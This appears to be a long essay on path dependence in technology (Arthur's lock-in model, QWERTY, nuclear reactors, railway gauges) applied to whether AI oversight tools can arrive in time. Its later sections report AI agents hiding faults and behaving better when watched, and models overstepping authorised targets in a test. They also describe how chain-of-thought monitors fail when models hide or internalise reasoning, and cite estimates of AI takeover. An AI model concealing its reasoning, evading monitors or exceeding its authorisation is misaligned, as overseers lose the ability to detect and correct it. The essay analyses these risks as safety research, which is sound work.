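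The early internet was also fragile. Worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and Kapoor and Narayanan recall that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The internet survived, and companies responded with automated testing, better patches and rewards for people who reported flaws. But web encryption took about 25 years to become nearly universal. If a gap in AI oversight lasted that long and carried a 2 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 40 per cent. To keep the total below 10 per cent, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.4 per cent or lower.

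A fix also has to be worthwhile for whoever has to make it. Suppose a flaw does $4 million of damage a year for ten years, and a company could fix it for $10 million. The fix would save the world a net $30 million. But if the company bears only a tenth of the damage, it would spend $10 million to save $4 million, so it leaves the flaw alone. A costly mistake is less likely to last when the people who can repair it also gain from the repair. This is one reason the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets stay stuck with badly inferior technologies.

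Whether a company bears the damage depends partly on whether anyone can trace it to the company. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with social media. When a self-driving car hits someone, everybody knows whose car it was. The self-driving company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more careful rival Waymo. Researchers still disagree about how much harm the feeds on social media do, and social media companies have had less reason to change.

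### Agents that hide their faults

Many of an agent's mistakes meet these conditions. If it books the wrong flight, the customer complains, the loss is small, and the developer who fixes the problem wins business. Concealed faults are harder to repair, and an agent, unlike a routing protocol, might behave better when engineers are watching.

Ordinary testing can then mislead developers. Suppose 100 agents are faulty and 10 of them hide it. Tests catch 90 per cent of the open faults and 20 per cent of the hidden ones. Developers repair the 83 agents they catch, and the number of failures drops sharply. Of the 17 faulty agents left, 8 hide their faults, so the hidden share has risen from 10 to 47 per cent.

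A bad order could itself make the mistake harder to repair. If interpretability arrives late, for example, people lack the tool they would need to see the harm the delay is causing.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. They expect organisations to try an agent on less important work first, and advances in AI to improve the detection of deception. Defenders could also examine an agent's internals, though the benefit depends partly on investment in interpretability. They therefore assume some progress in interpretability, the capability whose late arrival is the problem. A trial on less important work also proves little about an agent that behaves well until it has power.

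People who think mistakes of order can be repaired later can better support their view by pointing to defences that work whatever an agent intends. A bank can cap the amount an agent may transfer, keep it out of systems it doesn't need and make its actions reversible, so that the bank can survive a fault it never detected. But these limits make agents less useful, and a company will be tempted to relax them once its agents have behaved well for a year or two.

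Some people doubt that the first serious failure will be survivable. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who wrote the October 2026 essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, said in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that there was a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He thinks people would have very little chance of controlling such a system even if its developers had trained it entirely inside a data centre. If he is right, slow adoption of AI by hospitals and banks would make little difference. These are personal estimates, but the small failures of 2026 do little to refute them, because those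 failures involved much weaker systems.

The incentives to fix an agent depend on whose agent it is. A company that restricts its own agent protects itself immediately, as a website does by adopting HTTPS. Checking other people's agents is more like securing internet routing, because a certificate listing the safety tests an agent passed is worthless until the businesses it deals with check certificates. The leading developers could do what the browser makers did, since they can update the models most people use, but they can't update open-weight copies that people run themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, which would give the companies a reason to pay for repairs.

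### Resistance and dependence

Repair also requires someone to demand it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI, focusing on two. Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes lesser harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, building up until society collapses. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes their place in each. Jedlička objects that both scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, so that society slides towards disaster and hardly anyone organises to stop it.

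He thinks history makes this unlikely. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI. He grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also expects opposition from workers and companies that come to depend on AI, who could form a rich and powerful bloc in its defence. His examples make it plausible that a bad course of AI development could change, but they don't show that the change would improve safety. Protesters might win protection for their jobs while the agents remain uninspected, or the dispute might become violent.

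Whether a mistake can be repaired later depends on whether the cost of repair grows faster than the public's willingness to pay for it. Suppose that making the world's agents inspectable would cost 10 units today, and that the cost rises by 20 per cent a year as more of the economy comes to rely on them. Suppose also that the public is willing to spend 5 units today. If that willingness grows by 50 per cent a year, it overtakes the cost after a little more than three years, but if it grows by only 15 per cent a year, it never does.

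Anyone who predicts a permanent loss of control therefore has to explain why opposition would come too late or fail. Kulveit and colleagues explain part of this by arguing that security forces equipped with AI would prevent a revolution. Those who predict repair have to explain who will notice the fault, why they will act and how they will prevail over the people who profit from leaving it alone. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer these questions for a bad sepsis tool or a reckless self-driving car company, but their answer is much less complete for an agent that hides its faults, because the people who would have to act may not know about them.

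## Whether small early events lock in a technology: the theory and the standards contests

If a mistake gets harder to fix as people come to rely on it, early events could matter a great deal, even if they happen by chance. In 1890, the economist Alfred Marshall considered firms whose advantages increase as they grow. He guessed that the market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, but he could not say which firm that would be. In the 1980s, Arthur worked out how chance could decide which firm wins.

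One of Arthur's examples was the competition between steam, electric and petrol cars in the 1890s. According to *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), petrol gained its edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol, and steam never caught up. Arthur thought steam might have turned out better than petrol if it had been developed as much.

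### Arthur's model

A technology has increasing returns if it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. This can happen because engineers learn from experience, as when supersonic aircraft improved quickly once they were flying. It can also happen because users benefit from each other, as fax machine owners did.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives the standard version of the model. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time, and each must immediately choose one and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but nobody can predict the order they will arrive in. Each buyer chooses whichever technology is worth more to them when they arrive.

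Suppose two technologies, A and B, compete. A's fans value A at 20 and B at 11, B's fans do the reverse, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 to its value for everyone. If A leads by four adopters, its lead adds 8 to its value relative to B, so a fan of B compares 19 for A with 20 for B and still buys B. If A leads by five, the fan compares 21 with 20 and buys A. So does every later buyer, and A's lead can only grow. If B gets five ahead, it wins the same way.

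Until then, each buyer chooses their favourite, so A's lead is equally likely to go up or down by one. This is a random walk, and the leads of plus and minus five are called absorbing barriers because the walk never comes back from them. A's chance of winning from any lead in between is the average of its chances one step up and one step down. It therefore rises in a straight line from 0 at minus five to 1 at plus five, so it equals (5 + lead)/10.

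| A's lead | Chance that A wins | Average number of further buyers before the market is decided |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 |
| 1 | 60% | 24 |
| 2 | 70% | 21 |
| 3 | 80% | 16 |
| 4 | 90% | 9 |

If the first two buyers happen to prefer A, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 70 per cent. On average, the first 25 buyers determine which technology wins, even if millions more buy later.

Chance matters less when each adoption adds little to a technology's value. The economic historian Douglas Puffert works through a version in which every ten earlier adopters add 1 to a technology's value, and buyers value their favourite only 2 more than its rival. Technology A then needs a lead of more than 20 adopters to win over everybody, and two lucky adoptions raise its chance of doing so from 50 to only about 55 per cent.

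*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* shows that the order of arrival matters here in the strict sense that Page's urn failed to meet. Suppose five buyers prefer technology A and five prefer B. If A's fans arrive first, A gets five sales ahead and all ten people buy A. If B's fans arrive first, all ten buy B. If the two groups alternate, each technology sells five.

The model also suggests that correcting an outcome is cheap early and expensive later. When A leads by 10, B's fans value A 11 more than B, and A's fans value it 29 more. A subsidy of 12 for each buyer of B would bring B's fans back. When A leads by 100, the gaps are 191 and 209. A subsidy of 150 would then change nothing, and one of 210 would make every new buyer choose B. Arthur warned that this makes any government attempt to keep two such technologies in balance precarious.

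### When lock-in disappears

Lock-in depends entirely on increasing returns. With diminishing returns, a technology gets less attractive as more people use it. Hydroelectric power works this way because builders use the best dam sites first. Suppose each earlier adopter lowers a technology's value by 2. Once A is five adopters ahead, even buyers who would otherwise favor A choose B, so the lead shrinks. The barriers now reflect the walk instead of absorbing it. After 1,000 buyers, A's market share will be within about a quarter of a percentage point of half, whatever order the buyers came in.

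If earlier adopters don't influence later ones, people buy whichever technology they prefer. One technology's lead can still grow, but it becomes trivial compared with the size of the market. After 10,000 buyers the lead is typically about 100, which gives the leading technology 50.5 per cent of the market.

Arthur also allowed that increasing returns might run out. If earlier adopters in the first example could never add more than 8 to a technology's value, a fan of B would never value A above 19, and both technologies would survive. Anyone who claims that an early lead is permanent therefore has to show that the benefits of the lead keep growing until they outweigh people's reasons for choosing something else.

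### Foresight and ownership

Neither technology is better in the example so far. Arthur used a different example to show that an inferior technology can win. All buyers have the same tastes. The first ten would each get 10 from A or 4 from B. Every ten adopters of A raise its value to each later buyer by 1, while every ten adopters of B would raise its value by 3. The first buyer takes A because it is worth more at that point, and so does everyone after. A hundred buyers get a total value of 1,450 from A, though B would have given them 1,750.

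Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that somebody could make money by preventing lock-in to A. If buyers knew the figures and expected a large market, they would all choose B. Otherwise, B's owner could match what A offers by paying the first ten buyers 6 each and the next ten 3 each, 90 in all. From the 31st buyer onwards, B would be worth more than an undeveloped A, by 3 at first and eventually by 21, so the owner could charge the last 70 buyers up to 840 in total.

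Arthur assumed that nobody owned either technology. That is true of a railway gauge and of many published methods for making AI safe, whose inventors cannot charge later users to recover an early loss. Ownership also helps only if the owner knows which technology will be better, and Puffert points out that in most real cases nobody knew.

A technology's owner can overcome a rival's head start, as happened with video recorders. Sony launched its Betamax format in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Its small cassettes held one hour of tape at first and later two. In the summer of 1977, the American company RCA began selling machines that used the rival VHS format and recorded for four hours. Within months they were outselling Betamax. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that buyers wanted longer recordings and got them. Puffert adds that manufacturers and shops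 then backed VHS partly because they saw others backing it, and that film rentals finally drove Betamax out of the market. So increasing returns helped VHS win even though Betamax had reached the market first.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis sort these outcomes by whether anybody could have done better. First-degree path dependence does no harm. A child who happens to part their hair on the left may do so for life, and be just as happy as if they had parted it on the right. Path dependence is second-degree if the choice turns out badly but nobody could have known that at the time. It is third-degree if people knew of a better, feasible option and still passed it over. Only this last case is an error someone could have corrected, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that anyone has proved a single example.

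Suppose AI agents become reliable before anyone can inspect them, and this ends badly. If nobody could have foreseen it, the path dependence would be second-degree. But people have foreseen it, Amodei among them, so the argument would be about whether inspection tools could feasibly have come first. Those who think the order cannot be chosen say they could not. If they are right, even a disaster that everyone predicted would not count as third-degree.

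The test is strict because Liebowitz and Margolis count the cost of reaching an agreement. If that cost exceeds what everyone would gain, they consider the existing arrangement efficient. Puffert's best counterexample is British railways, which carried coal in small, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert describes research by Scott that found larger, modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 per cent and given society a return of about 24 per cent.

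The railways didn't replace the old wagons because the collieries owned many of them. The law made the railways either carry these wagons at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation, and most of the savings would have come only after a large share of the wagons had gone. The change came quickly once the government had nationalised both industries after the Second World War. An agreement to replace the wagons had been too expensive mainly because of rules that Parliament could have changed. Scott did not work out whether changing them earlier would have been worth the trouble, so even this case may not be third-degree. But it is a good reason to ask how much of the cost comes from current law when someone says that AI companies can't afford to coordinate.

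### The QWERTY keyboard

The keyboard is the most famous case, and most of what people repeat about it is wrong or at least doubtful. Christopher Sholes, a printer from Milwaukee, developed the QWERTY layout for an early typewriter, which the arms maker Remington began producing in 1873. It sold badly, and David estimated that America had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon offered other layouts, including one whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words.

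David thought the decisive event was the invention of touch typing in the late 1880s, because its teachers taught it on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because they could hire typists trained on them, which gave more typists a reason to learn QWERTY. A manufacturer could rearrange a machine's keys cheaply, while a typist who switched keyboards had to learn again from the beginning. Between 1895 and 1905, the main rival manufacturers began to offer QWERTY too.

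David relied on a wartime US Navy experiment to show that QWERTY was inferior to the keyboard layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. The Navy reported that typists who switched to Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of their retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis eventually found a copy of the Navy's report in a Vermont farmhouse attic, and they describe the report in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996).

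Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard, and their speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute, or 75 per cent. Another 18 took extra training on QWERTY and improved by 28 per cent. But the experimenters compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, and the QWERTY group's first four tests with its last four. Just averaging the first four tests cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, the Navy's leading expert on such studies, owned the keyboard's patent and, by a later account, ran the experiment himself.

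A 1956 government trial had the opposite result. Ten typists trained on the new layout for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to regain their old speeds. After that, ten matched typists who practised on QWERTY improved faster than they did. The sample was small, with only twenty people. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed these trials and the studies of hand movements, and concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative.

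They may have slightly overstated their case. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, timed eight experienced typists typing common letter pairs on both layouts and found the Dvorak layout 4 per cent faster. Puffert cites the design expert Donald Norman's estimate of about 10 per cent.

On these figures, a typist needs far longer than the Navy's ten days to make up the time spent retraining. If retraining takes 100 hours and then saves 4 per cent of the typist's time, making up those hours takes 2,500 hours of typing. At four hours a day, that is about two and a half years, or one year if the saving is 10 per cent. If the 1956 trial is right, the typist would have gained more by spending the 100 hours practising on QWERTY. So people who already know QWERTY are not making a mistake by keeping it.

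In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) also defend the original design. The metal arms that printed the letters in Sholes's machine hung in a ring, and neighbouring arms tended to jam when struck in succession. Sholes therefore placed letters that rarely occur together in English next to each other in the ring. Typing the 145,000 words of a book by Mark Twain would have struck neighbouring arms in succession 146 times, about once every thousand words, compared with 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout in the same machine.

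Galbraith and Kay conclude that QWERTY was no accident and that economists should stop using it as an example of path dependence. They are convincing on the first point. But the layout remained after typewriters with a different mechanism took over from about 1900, and it remains on computers, which have no arms to jam. Arthur thought technologies most often get locked in this way. People adopt a technology for good reasons, and by the time those reasons disappear, too many other things depend on it. Galbraith and Kay reply that QWERTY survived on merit, since it makes typists alternate hands for four of the five most common three-letter sequences, and that anyone can now change their layout with free software. Few people do, which fits their view, but the reason could also be that switching would make people only slightly faster and leave them fumbling on everyone else's keyboard.

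David's account of how QWERTY won is still unsettled. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that typists on other layouts also won speed contests, which refutes the popular story that a single contest in 1888 made QWERTY the standard. Puffert notes that they never answered David's point about who taught touch typing. They suggested that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that the manufacturers did so in the years that mattered.

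QWERTY has lasted more than 150 years, so early choices can persist for a long time without any law or ruler to enforce them. But even on Norman's estimate, it reduces typing efficiency by only about 10 per cent. Lock-in may well be common when the stakes are low, because nobody has much reason to switch. The keyboard is therefore weak evidence about whether people would tolerate an equally old mistake that was deadly.

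### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear reactors are a better test because safety was at stake. Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The economist Robin Cowan argued in a 1990 study, summarised by Puffert, that this design won because of the US Navy. Admiral Hyman Rickover chose it for submarines, and the first nuclear-powered submarine, USS Nautilus, was launched in January 1954. A month earlier, President Eisenhower had promised the United Nations peaceful uses of atomic energy, and adapting a naval reactor was the quickest way to keep that promise. Engineers then learned more about light water from each new plant, so it remained the sensible choice for the next one.

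The Navy had good technical reasons to choose light water. What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Development History* explains that neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, the main alternative. A water reactor can therefore fit inside a submarine, and sailors already knew how to run water systems. The second nuclear submarine, USS Seawolf, started out with a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which the Navy replaced after a few years. Power stations have plenty of room, so light water may not have been the best choice for them, but the Cold War left little time to consider that question.

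Light water wasn't first in the civilian market. According to John Lindberg's article in Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the early years, partly because they could also make plutonium for weapons. Britain and France spent 15 years trying to make them the world's standard. A history quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* dates the last sale of a gas-cooled reactor to 1967. By the end of 1975, Canada's heavy-water design was light water's only remaining competitor. Being first to market evidently mattered less than the engineering experience and public money behind the American light-water design.

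Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) states flatly that light water reactors blocked alternatives that were both safer and cheaper. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* similarly argues that path dependence kept engineers from developing a safer design, even after severe accidents. Cowan, more cautiously, argued only that other designs might have proved superior if they had been developed as much.

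The alternatives to light-water reactors have a mixed record. Cheryl Rofer's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* (2015) describes two American sodium-cooled reactors that partially melted down, in 1955 and 1966. Rofer, who worked on reactors at Los Alamos in the 1960s, considers that decade's experiments "barely proof of concept" for the designs people now want to revive. The sodium reactors' failures don't count against molten-salt designs, but nobody has run the alternatives on anything like the scale of light water, so nobody knows how safe they would have become. Reactors also can't be compared in a small experiment, as keyboards were when eight typists tried both. Increasing returns always cause this problem, because the losing technology stays undeveloped.

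Rofer's own complaint is that from about 1968, Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, put nearly all of its effort into a new type of reactor that would produce more fuel than it used. He ended the national laboratories' work on other designs and cut back their safety research, including studies of what happens when a water-cooled reactor loses its coolant. Naval reactors and the first power station had run for a decade without serious trouble, which people could take as proof that they had mastered safety. Loss of coolant later caused the meltdowns at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. Rofer thinks continued research might have led to changes in time to prevent them.

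That is also a guess about what would have happened, but it needs fewer assumptions than the claim about a lost safer reactor, because it only requires people to have kept studying the design they had, rather than to have chosen a different one in the 1950s. If she is right, part of the damage that people attribute to lock-in came from a decision that officials could have reversed in any year of the 1970s.

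Leaving the light-water design itself is much harder. Lindberg lists three things that might make it possible: a crisis in the existing technology, a change in regulation, or a niche market where a newcomer can gain experience. Crises have already happened, but buyers did not switch to other designs. He thinks that if the public lost confidence in light water, it would more likely give up nuclear power altogether. Regulators wrote their rules while light water was taking over, so a different design has trouble getting a licence. He has more hope for niches such as industrial heat and desalination.

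### Railway gauge

A railway's gauge is the distance between its rails. More than half of the world's railways use 4 feet 8½ inches, because George Stephenson had worked with that width on a horse-drawn coal line near Newcastle and saw no reason to change it. He used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many others. His rivals for that contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert, who tells the story, says most engineers since have wanted a wider gauge but don't think converting would be worth it.

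Railway gauges locked in region by region, so they only partly fit Arthur's model, in which one technology eventually takes everything. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s, and Australia and Argentina each still have three. A new line almost always copied the gauge of the line it connected to, and the trouble started when regional networks with different gauges met. Early builders planned for local traffic and didn't expect their lines to join up. Puffert attributes the cost of the mismatch to limited foresight, since the builders couldn't have known, which makes this a second-degree case.

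Some regions did later convert to a common gauge. North America standardised quickly once people wanted to send goods across the continent, helped by companies that owned lines in several regions and by cooperation among the others. England's Great Western Railway kept its own gauge for over half a century before giving it up in 1892. Other regions had grown too large to convert by the time the benefits became clear. Spain's gauge has become a bigger problem as its trade with the rest of Europe has grown, but the estimated $5 billion cost has deterred the country from converting. Every region that has settled on one gauge has adopted one of the earliest gauges.

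When nobody converts to a common standard, engineers build adapters. On railways, they can lay a third rail so that trains of two gauges can share a line, and some Spanish trains have wheels that slide along their axles to fit French track. An adapter makes an old mistake easier to live with, but it also weakens the case for fixing it.

### Rival designs and complementary milestones

Arthur studied competing technologies, which he defined as those where adopting one tends to displace the other. Autonomy and interpretability are instead what economists call complements. A company that runs AI agents can also buy tools to inspect them, and the more agents it runs, the more useful the tools become. Typewriters and trained typists were also complements in David's story, because each made the other more valuable.

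When two technologies are complements, an early lead for one can help the other. Suppose an inspection tool costs 1,000 to develop and saves its owner 5 for every agent it checks. A company with 100 agents won't build it, but a company with 1,000 agents will get its money back five times over. So the keyboard case doesn't support the argument that interpretability can never catch up once autonomy is ahead. Interpretability and autonomy do compete for researchers and money, but success in one doesn't make the other useless to a buyer.

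The analogy is much closer for rival designs of agent. Suppose design A is hard to inspect and design B is easy to inspect, and their starting values are 10 and 4, as in Arthur's second example. Without inspection tools, B's openness adds no value and everyone buys A. Now suppose somebody invents tools that add 7 to the value of B. If the tools arrive before the first sale, B is worth 11 and wins the market. If they arrive after 50 people have bought A, A is worth 15 and B is still worth 11. The tools have to arrive within roughly the first ten sales to change the outcome.

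The order of the milestones could therefore have a lasting effect through the choice of design, even though the milestones are complements. For this to happen, an inspectable design has to exist as a real alternative, and the popular design has to improve as more people use it and be expensive to leave. Replacing rails and retraining typists was expensive, but AI companies replace their models every few months. If whatever surrounds the models, such as the chips and the software built on top of them, is just as easy to replace, an early lead for a design that is hard to inspect won't last. Researchers might also learn to inspect that design, which would make the order matter less, much as sliding wheels let Spanish trains run on tracks of different widths.

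Methods of verification can also compete to become the standard, because two organisations that want to check each other's agents need to agree on what counts as proof. The history of railway gauges suggests that the world could end up with several standards. America and China might each develop a way to certify agents that works well at home, and discover that the two are incompatible only when they try to negotiate a treaty. North America's railways managed to convert to a common gauge because the same companies often operated on both sides of a change in gauge, and no company or regulator is likely to be in that position between America and China.

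## How contingent AI's technical designs have been

An early lead for a hard-to-inspect design can do harm only if people could have built AI another way. Today's leading models are neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting billions of numbers that nobody can easily read. For decades, many researchers expected AI to follow rules written by people, which engineers could at least have read.

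### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks, for example, may owe some of their success to graphics chips developed for video games.

Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, three times between the 1960s and the 1980s, but large networks remained impractical for decades. Training one takes an enormous number of multiplications that can run at once, and ordinary processors could only do a few at a time. Graphics chips, developed for games, could do thousands. Hooker compares two projects that trained networks to recognise cats. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores. A year later, another team used two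 cores and four graphics chips.

Programming languages also made some AI designs easier to build than others. In the 1980s, many AI researchers used LISP and Prolog, which suited programs made of logical rules but were awkward for neural networks.

Hooker warned that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to try anything unusual. One of her examples is the capsule network, a 2017 design for recognising images that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on AI chips. A blog post from SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, describes the same problem. Modern AI chips are extremely good at multiplying grids of numbers, and an idea that needs something else is "at best a high-risk long shot". Chipmakers tune each new chip to the models people already use, which makes those models cheaper to run and more popular, an example of the increasing returns in Arthur's model.

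*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) extends Hooker's argument to software development tools. AI agents now write, test and revise programs, and Schieferdecker thinks a "software engineering lottery" will influence which kinds of agent succeed. An agent that fits the code, tests and skills a company already has will beat one that doesn't. The company may then rebuild its tests, records and working habits around one supplier's agents, and find it expensive to leave. If so, replacing the model every few months would not free the company from its early choice, because its tests, records and working habits would still depend on that supplier's agents. Schieferdecker supports this with research on cloud computing, where incompatible systems do make it hard for customers to leave, but has no measurements of how hard it is to switch agents.

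Hooker's history is better evidence that hardware can delay a technical design than that it can rule one out permanently. Neural networks spent about three decades out of favour and then took over almost the whole field. Hardware could still have changed the order in which AI's abilities arrived. If graphics chips had come 15 years later, rule-based AI would have had that much longer to improve. It is hard to say whether that would have been safer. Large rule-based programs also surprise the people who write them, and nobody ever got one to hold an open-ended conversation. Nobody knows what rule-based AI would have become with more development, and the same is true of the reactor designs that lost to light water.

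### Separate teams and similar results

The repeated invention of backpropagation also suggests that somebody would have built neural networks eventually, whatever the hardware. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept most of the method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar model, R1, four months later.

Such cases are weaker evidence than similar traits in lizards that evolved on separate islands, because AI companies read the same papers, hire each other's staff and buy the same chips. DeepSeek also knew from OpenAI's o1 that the approach worked. If every company builds transformers, that could be because transformers are the best design or because the companies all made the same early choice.

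*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that different models are converging on a shared way of representing the world. It tests whether two models treat the same things as similar, such as whether both place a picture of a dog closer to a wolf than to a bus. Better language models agreed more closely with models trained on images, but the agreement was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

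Later work supports a narrower kind of convergence. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) cites two 2025 studies as evidence that language models develop in surprisingly similar ways when researchers change only the random numbers that start the training. This similarity would give a tool built to inspect one model a better chance of working on the next. But it is weak evidence of how models behave, because two models could represent deception in the same way and still differ in how often they deceive.

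### What has joined the transformer

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. It processes text by comparing each word with the words before it, which takes much more computation as documents get longer. A state-space model instead keeps a running summary of fixed size. A text diffusion model starts with a rough version of a whole passage and refines it in several rounds. A latent-reasoning model performs its intermediate reasoning steps in numbers that are never turned into words.

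Developers have mostly combined these alternatives with transformers so far. IBM's Granite 4.0 models, released in 2025, combine state-space layers with transformer layers. Google showed an experimental diffusion model, Gemini Diffusion, the same year. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the industry could neglect text diffusion because its chips suit transformers, even if diffusion would be better in the long run. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) found working research models that use latent reasoning, but no confirmed case of a leading model that reasons entirely this way.

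OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may already be a partial case. In September, Fortune (2026) described reports that the model is a "looped" transformer, which runs its data through the same layers several times before it writes each word. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accused the publication that broke the story of causing undue alarm, and said the company had limited its use of the technique. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka questions whether looping has much to do with hidden reasoning.

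### Reasoning in readable text

The looped design worries safety researchers because it could affect a model's written reasoning. Leading models work through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) points out that models do this mainly because it improves their answers. But a second AI model can also read the steps and flag anything suspicious. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that this kind of monitoring, had it been running, would probably have caught the agents in the hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

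Chains of thought are readable partly because the models first learned from human writing, so their words mostly mean what people mean by them. Nobody designed chains of thought as a safeguard, and AI could have developed differently. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, and it reasoned without using words. If the first capable agents had grown out of systems like that, their overseers would have had no written reasoning to read.

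The structure of the transformer also helps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) explains that information in a transformer moves from earlier layers to later ones, and can only return to the earlier layers as written text. The model therefore has to use that text as working memory for long reasoning. If a model has 100 layers that can each do one step, a problem that needs 1,000 sequential steps takes ten passes through the layers, and the model writes a word after each pass. If it instead looped through the layers five times per word, it could do 500 steps before each word and would need to write only two.

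The 2025 paper, whose authors included researchers from rival AI companies, called this a "new and fragile opportunity" and warned that developers could lose it in several ways. If training rewards only correct answers, the model's written reasoning may drift away from ordinary language. If developers punish a model for suspicious reasoning, it may learn to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour. A latent-reasoning design could remove the need for written reasoning altogether.

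Davies and Bearman list five conditions for the safeguard to work. The model must need written reasoning for complex work, and that reasoning must be readable and reflect what the model actually computed. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and must catch more of it than it would by watching the model's actions alone. Even if each condition held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only 59 per cent of the time.

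### The 2026 measurements

A little over a year after the warning, OpenAI reported a large drop in monitorability in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied the model's release in September. Astra was significantly harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, quotes OpenAI's explanation that Astra's chain of thought contained less incriminating information when it misbehaved. Davies and Bearman add that Astra can do a much wider range of tasks without any written reasoning.

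Astra also scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of how well a model can control its own chain of thought, with 60.9 per cent against 16.1 per cent, according to Forkast. A model with that much control over its chain of thought could leave out of it whatever a monitor is looking for.

Some evidence is more reassuring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals messages inside innocent-looking text, and most of the worrying results came from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitor. Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models but still wrote legible and informative reasoning. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) found that larger models follow their written steps more closely, which would make the text a better guide to what they are doing. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* used a benchmark to show that monitors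 do better when the crucial information shapes the intermediate reasoning than when it mainly affects the final answer. So chains of thought may still reveal long, difficult schemes after they have stopped revealing simple misbehaviour.

OpenAI also describes Astra as its best-aligned model. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But weaker monitoring can offset better behaviour. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 10 tasks out of 1,000 and its monitor catches 9 of them, while a newer model misbehaves in only 2 and its monitor catches 1. Each model then has one act of misbehaviour that goes unnoticed. OpenAI warned in an update to the system card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

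Chains of thought are the best example so far of a technical accident that made AI safer, and they show that a good early design can be easy to lose. Readable reasoning arrived before agents were very capable, as people who want protection first would have chosen, but it started to weaken within about two years of o1. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish a measurement for each of the five conditions, partly so that each company can see that its rivals are also making sacrifices to keep reasoning readable. Between them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published all five measurements, but no single company had published them all. Publicity may not be enough, though, since OpenAI disclosed Astra's problem and released the model anyway.

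### Rerunning history in training

Researchers can test directly whether order matters in training, because they can train the same model several times and change only the order of events. They can't rerun the rest of AI's history this way, for example with different chips.

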